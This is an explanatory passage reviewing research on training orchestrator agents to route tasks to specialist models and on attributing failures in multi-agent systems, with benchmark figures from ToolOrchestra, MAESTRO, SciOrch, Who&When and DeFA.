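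The table gives accuracy in per cent. ToolOrchestra's figures are for the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. MAESTRO's figures are averages over ten benchmarks, and SciOrch's main test has 240 questions.

| System | Reward | Signal for single steps | Orchestrator before training | After training | Best single model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
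| ToolOrchestra | Correct result, cost, speed and the user's preferences | None | 30.6 | 37.1 | 35.1 (GPT-5 with search and code) |
| MAESTRO | Correct answer, with a penalty for invalid format | None | 52.7 | 70.1 | 69.3 (GPT-5) |
| SciOrch | Correct answer | Yes, calculated from final answers | 40.0 | 56.7 | 52.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

ToolOrchestra gives one reward to each trajectory. A failed attempt gets 0, whatever it cost. For a successful one, the method scales cost, speed and the number of calls to each tool from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts, then adds them up, weighted by the user's preferences. If two attempts succeed, the cheaper one usually gets a higher reward. If the museum prefers a certain translation model, counting calls could mean that a second, needless call to it raises the reward, unless the weights for cost and speed cancel the gain.

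Training raised accuracy and cut the average cost of a question from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. A strong model isn't necessarily a good orchestrator. When Su and colleagues let GPT-5 choose among the same models without training it for the task, it sent most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini and scored 21.2%, well below its score with search and code alone.

Su and colleagues also replaced the specialist and general models with others that the orchestrator hadn't used in training. The orchestrator had only short descriptions of the new models, written by another model that had seen each one attempt ten tasks. It still did better than the six untrained orchestrators, scoring 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam against 17.8% for the best of them. But its score fell by 15 points, and its cost almost quadrupled to 34.8 cents. The untrained orchestrators' scores fell too, and the new set didn't include GPT-5,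 so the fall may be due more to weaker models than to worse choices by the orchestrator.

MAESTRO's reward is simpler. A correct answer earns 1, and a trajectory loses 1 if it breaks any format rule, such as by naming a model that doesn't exist. A program therefore checks every call, but the penalty applies to the whole trajectory rather than the call that broke the rule. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered average accuracy by 8.8 points. If that average covers the same ten benchmarks, an orchestrator trained only on the format penalty would have reached about 61%, roughly halfway between the untrained and fully trained versions. Much of the gain may thus come from learning to write valid calls, which doesn't require judging whether a call was wise.

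Wu and colleagues also added two new models and four new skills (instructions for particular kinds of task) without retraining the orchestrator. Average accuracy on four further benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 59.5%. The researchers had tailored the new skills to those benchmarks, so the test was easier than handling an unfamiliar tool in everyday use.

ToolOrchestra and MAESTRO show that an agent can learn to choose among models from outcome rewards, without step supervision, but neither experiment shows whether step supervision would have helped.

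SciOrch does give each step its own signal, although no judge looks at the step. The method is a form of repeated continuation. During training, the orchestrator tries several actions from the same point and continues from each one until it submits an answer. The credit for an action is

credit = average result after this action − average result over all the actions tried at that point.

The branches share their earlier steps, so the orchestrator doesn't have to pay for those calls again.

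Guo and colleagues report that training on whole trajectories was unstable because the same early action appeared in both successful and failed attempts. Their ablation varies only how the data is collected, so it doesn't measure how much the step credit adds. It does show that the sampled actions need to be diverse. After one round of training, accuracy was 45.2% with the full method but 37.5% when the orchestrator sampled actions without any effort to diversify them, which is below the untrained model's 40.0%.

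SciOrch's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is also smaller than it appears in the table. The 56.7% comes from a single run. Over five runs, SciOrch averaged 55.2%, or about five more correct answers out of 240 than Gemini 3 Pro alone. Its calls cost $10.42 for the whole test, compared with $5.97 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Which model caused the failure?

SciOrch's orchestrator doesn't check the facts in the replies it receives, so a wrong reply can end up in the final answer. A developer then has to find out which model introduced the error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures by teams of language models with different roles, such as browsing the web or reading files. Finding which model is at fault in these teams is much the same problem as when the tools are translation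 or image models.

For each failure, three experts marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. To check whether an agent had overlooked something on a website, for instance, they had to visit the website.

GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole recording at once. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but it did so only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. These averages give equal weight to two parts of the dataset, one with recordings of at most 10 steps and the other with recordings of up to 130.

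Later methods have done much better, mainly by tracing how information passes between steps. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026), a model draws a graph of what each agent received and produced, and which later steps reused its output. A second model starts near the visible failure and works backwards, checking each link against the recording. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) also builds a graph of dependencies, then looks for the earliest error that would explain the failure.

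The next table combines both parts of Who&When, so that every failure counts equally. The GPT-4o figures average results from tests where the judge had the correct answer to the task and tests where it didn't.

| Method | Judge | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 24 | 14 |
| Whole recording at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53 | 10 |
| One step at a time, 2025 | GPT-4o | 32 | 16 |
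| Whole recording at once, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 63 | 18 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 47 |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72 | 53 |

With the same model, DeFA found the right step almost three times as often as a single reading did. The difference between DeFA and Adaptive Influence Graphs could be due to chance, and the two used different judges. Long recordings remain difficult. On the subset with recordings of up to 130 steps, Bakish and colleagues' method found the right step only 29% of the time.

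One of Deng and colleagues' examples shows what the graph adds. A team of agents had to count the films common to two rankings. The browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA compared the table with the second agent's use of it and attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had. A judge that saw only the wrong count might have attributed the error to the retrieval or the last step.

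Some failures have no single decisive step, though. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examined 596 failures in simulated customer service and could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. A failure can also have several causes. If the museum's agent doesn't name the language and the translation model chooses Spanish without asking, correcting either mistake would save the poster. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark whose expert labels allow more than one defensible attribution.

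Blaming the earliest decisive error also suits debugging better than training. Suppose the agent's request was good, but the translation model returned Spanish anyway and the agent put the Spanish text on the poster. The rule assigns the failure to the translation model, which is what a developer needs to know. But if only that model's error is labeled, the agent learns nothing about checking replies.

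### Failures that only an image reveals

A text log might record that the image model returned a file without an error, even though the poster in the file has a misspelt headline. *Fine-MFA* (2026) measured how often diagnosing a failure requires images, using 270 failed runs by agents that operate computer screens or act in simulated physical environments. In 145 of them (54%), a judge needed the images to establish at least one critical fact, so a judge that reads only text would be unable to verify the cause.

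Agent-RewardBench (2025) tests how well models that can read images judge single steps in tasks that involve perception, planning and safety. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, covers whole recordings. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, of which 6,257 contain only text and the rest include images or video. Its makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know which step was at fault without asking annotators. On 100 recordings with images or video, DeFA raised the share of faulty steps correctly identified by 6 to 7 percentage points.

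However, planted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set of text games in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time and requires no understanding of the task. The image recordings may not have this flaw, but a high score on planted errors is weaker evidence than the same score on natural ones.

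These benchmarks mostly test agents that look at images to decide what to do. When an agent has an image model make a poster, judging the result also takes taste, and a test based on planted errors can't show which of two error-free posters is better.

### Three ways to supervise calls to specialist models

One design is to score the request and the output separately. Suppose an agent asks an image model for a museum poster. A judge would read the request first and could reject it before the museum pays for an image. The poster would get a second score, used to decide whether to keep it, try again or switch to another model. In training, the agent would be rewarded for good requests and for using the replies sensibly, but not penalized for the image model's spelling mistakes.

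The evidence for this comes mostly from diagnosing failures. When Bakish and colleagues added a summary of what each agent received and produced, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 52.0% of the 125 shorter recordings instead of 48.8%, a gain of only four recordings. It found the right step in another four with the full method, which also let the judge go back and inspect the recording. DeFA's larger gains came from a combination of changes, although removing the links between errors and their effects made it less accurate. There is some evidence that such diagnoses help agents improve. When Deng and colleagues fed the diagnoses into Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past attempts into written instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis.

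In ToolComp, separate labels did worse than whole-step labels, but none of the separate labels covered the tool's reply on its own, so the experiment didn't test this design.

Separate scores don't help if the judge can't tell good Basque from bad. A specialist judge for each domain would address that, and the data analysis judge described earlier slightly outperformed general models in its own field. MAESTRO provides indirect evidence that specialist knowledge matters. Without its expert models, average accuracy fell by 12.1 points, and accuracy on geometry problems fell from 77.4% to 22.3%. A step judge as small as MAESTRO's orchestrator would probably also struggle to tell whether an expert's geometry was right.

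A good judge of replies could raise accuracy substantially. Guo and colleagues found that on one set of scientific questions, at least one of three models was right 74% of the time, while the best single model was right 42% of the time. A judge that always recognised the right answer could therefore beat the best single model by 32 percentage points, although some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Existing reward models fall far short of this. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) used the lowest step score to locate the decisive error in Who&When, and found the task notably hard for reward models trained on other data.

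A judge from the specialist's own model family might approve its mistakes too readily. Su and colleagues see GPT-5's reliance on GPT-5-mini as a bias towards related models, and the same bias could affect judging. The judge might also make the same mistakes as the specialist. A second translation model that learned from the same Basque texts could misread the same phrase, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the translation is right.

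The third design, which SciOrch uses, works out the credit from the final result. The judge doesn't need any Basque, and the credit reflects how well a request works with a particular specialist. A request that suits one image model may confuse another, and a judge that reads only the request might not detect this. SciOrch's results show that an orchestrator can learn from this kind of credit, but not that it learns more than it would from whole-trajectory rewards.

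This design also needs a final result that someone can score. SciOrch has one because its questions have definite answers. For the poster, the museum's acceptance could be that result, but the museum won't review hundreds of versions. A model could replace the museum as judge, but it would have to assess both the Basque and the design, which raises again the question of what the judge knows.

The specialist's randomness adds to the expense. SciOrch builds a tree with 64 endings for each question and saves money by branching where the actions tried so far have had the most different results. With an image model, these differences can easily be due to chance. Two requests that each succeed 70% of the time will have different results in 42% of single comparisons. The search would spend money exploring choices that don't matter unless it repeated each request several times before comparing them.
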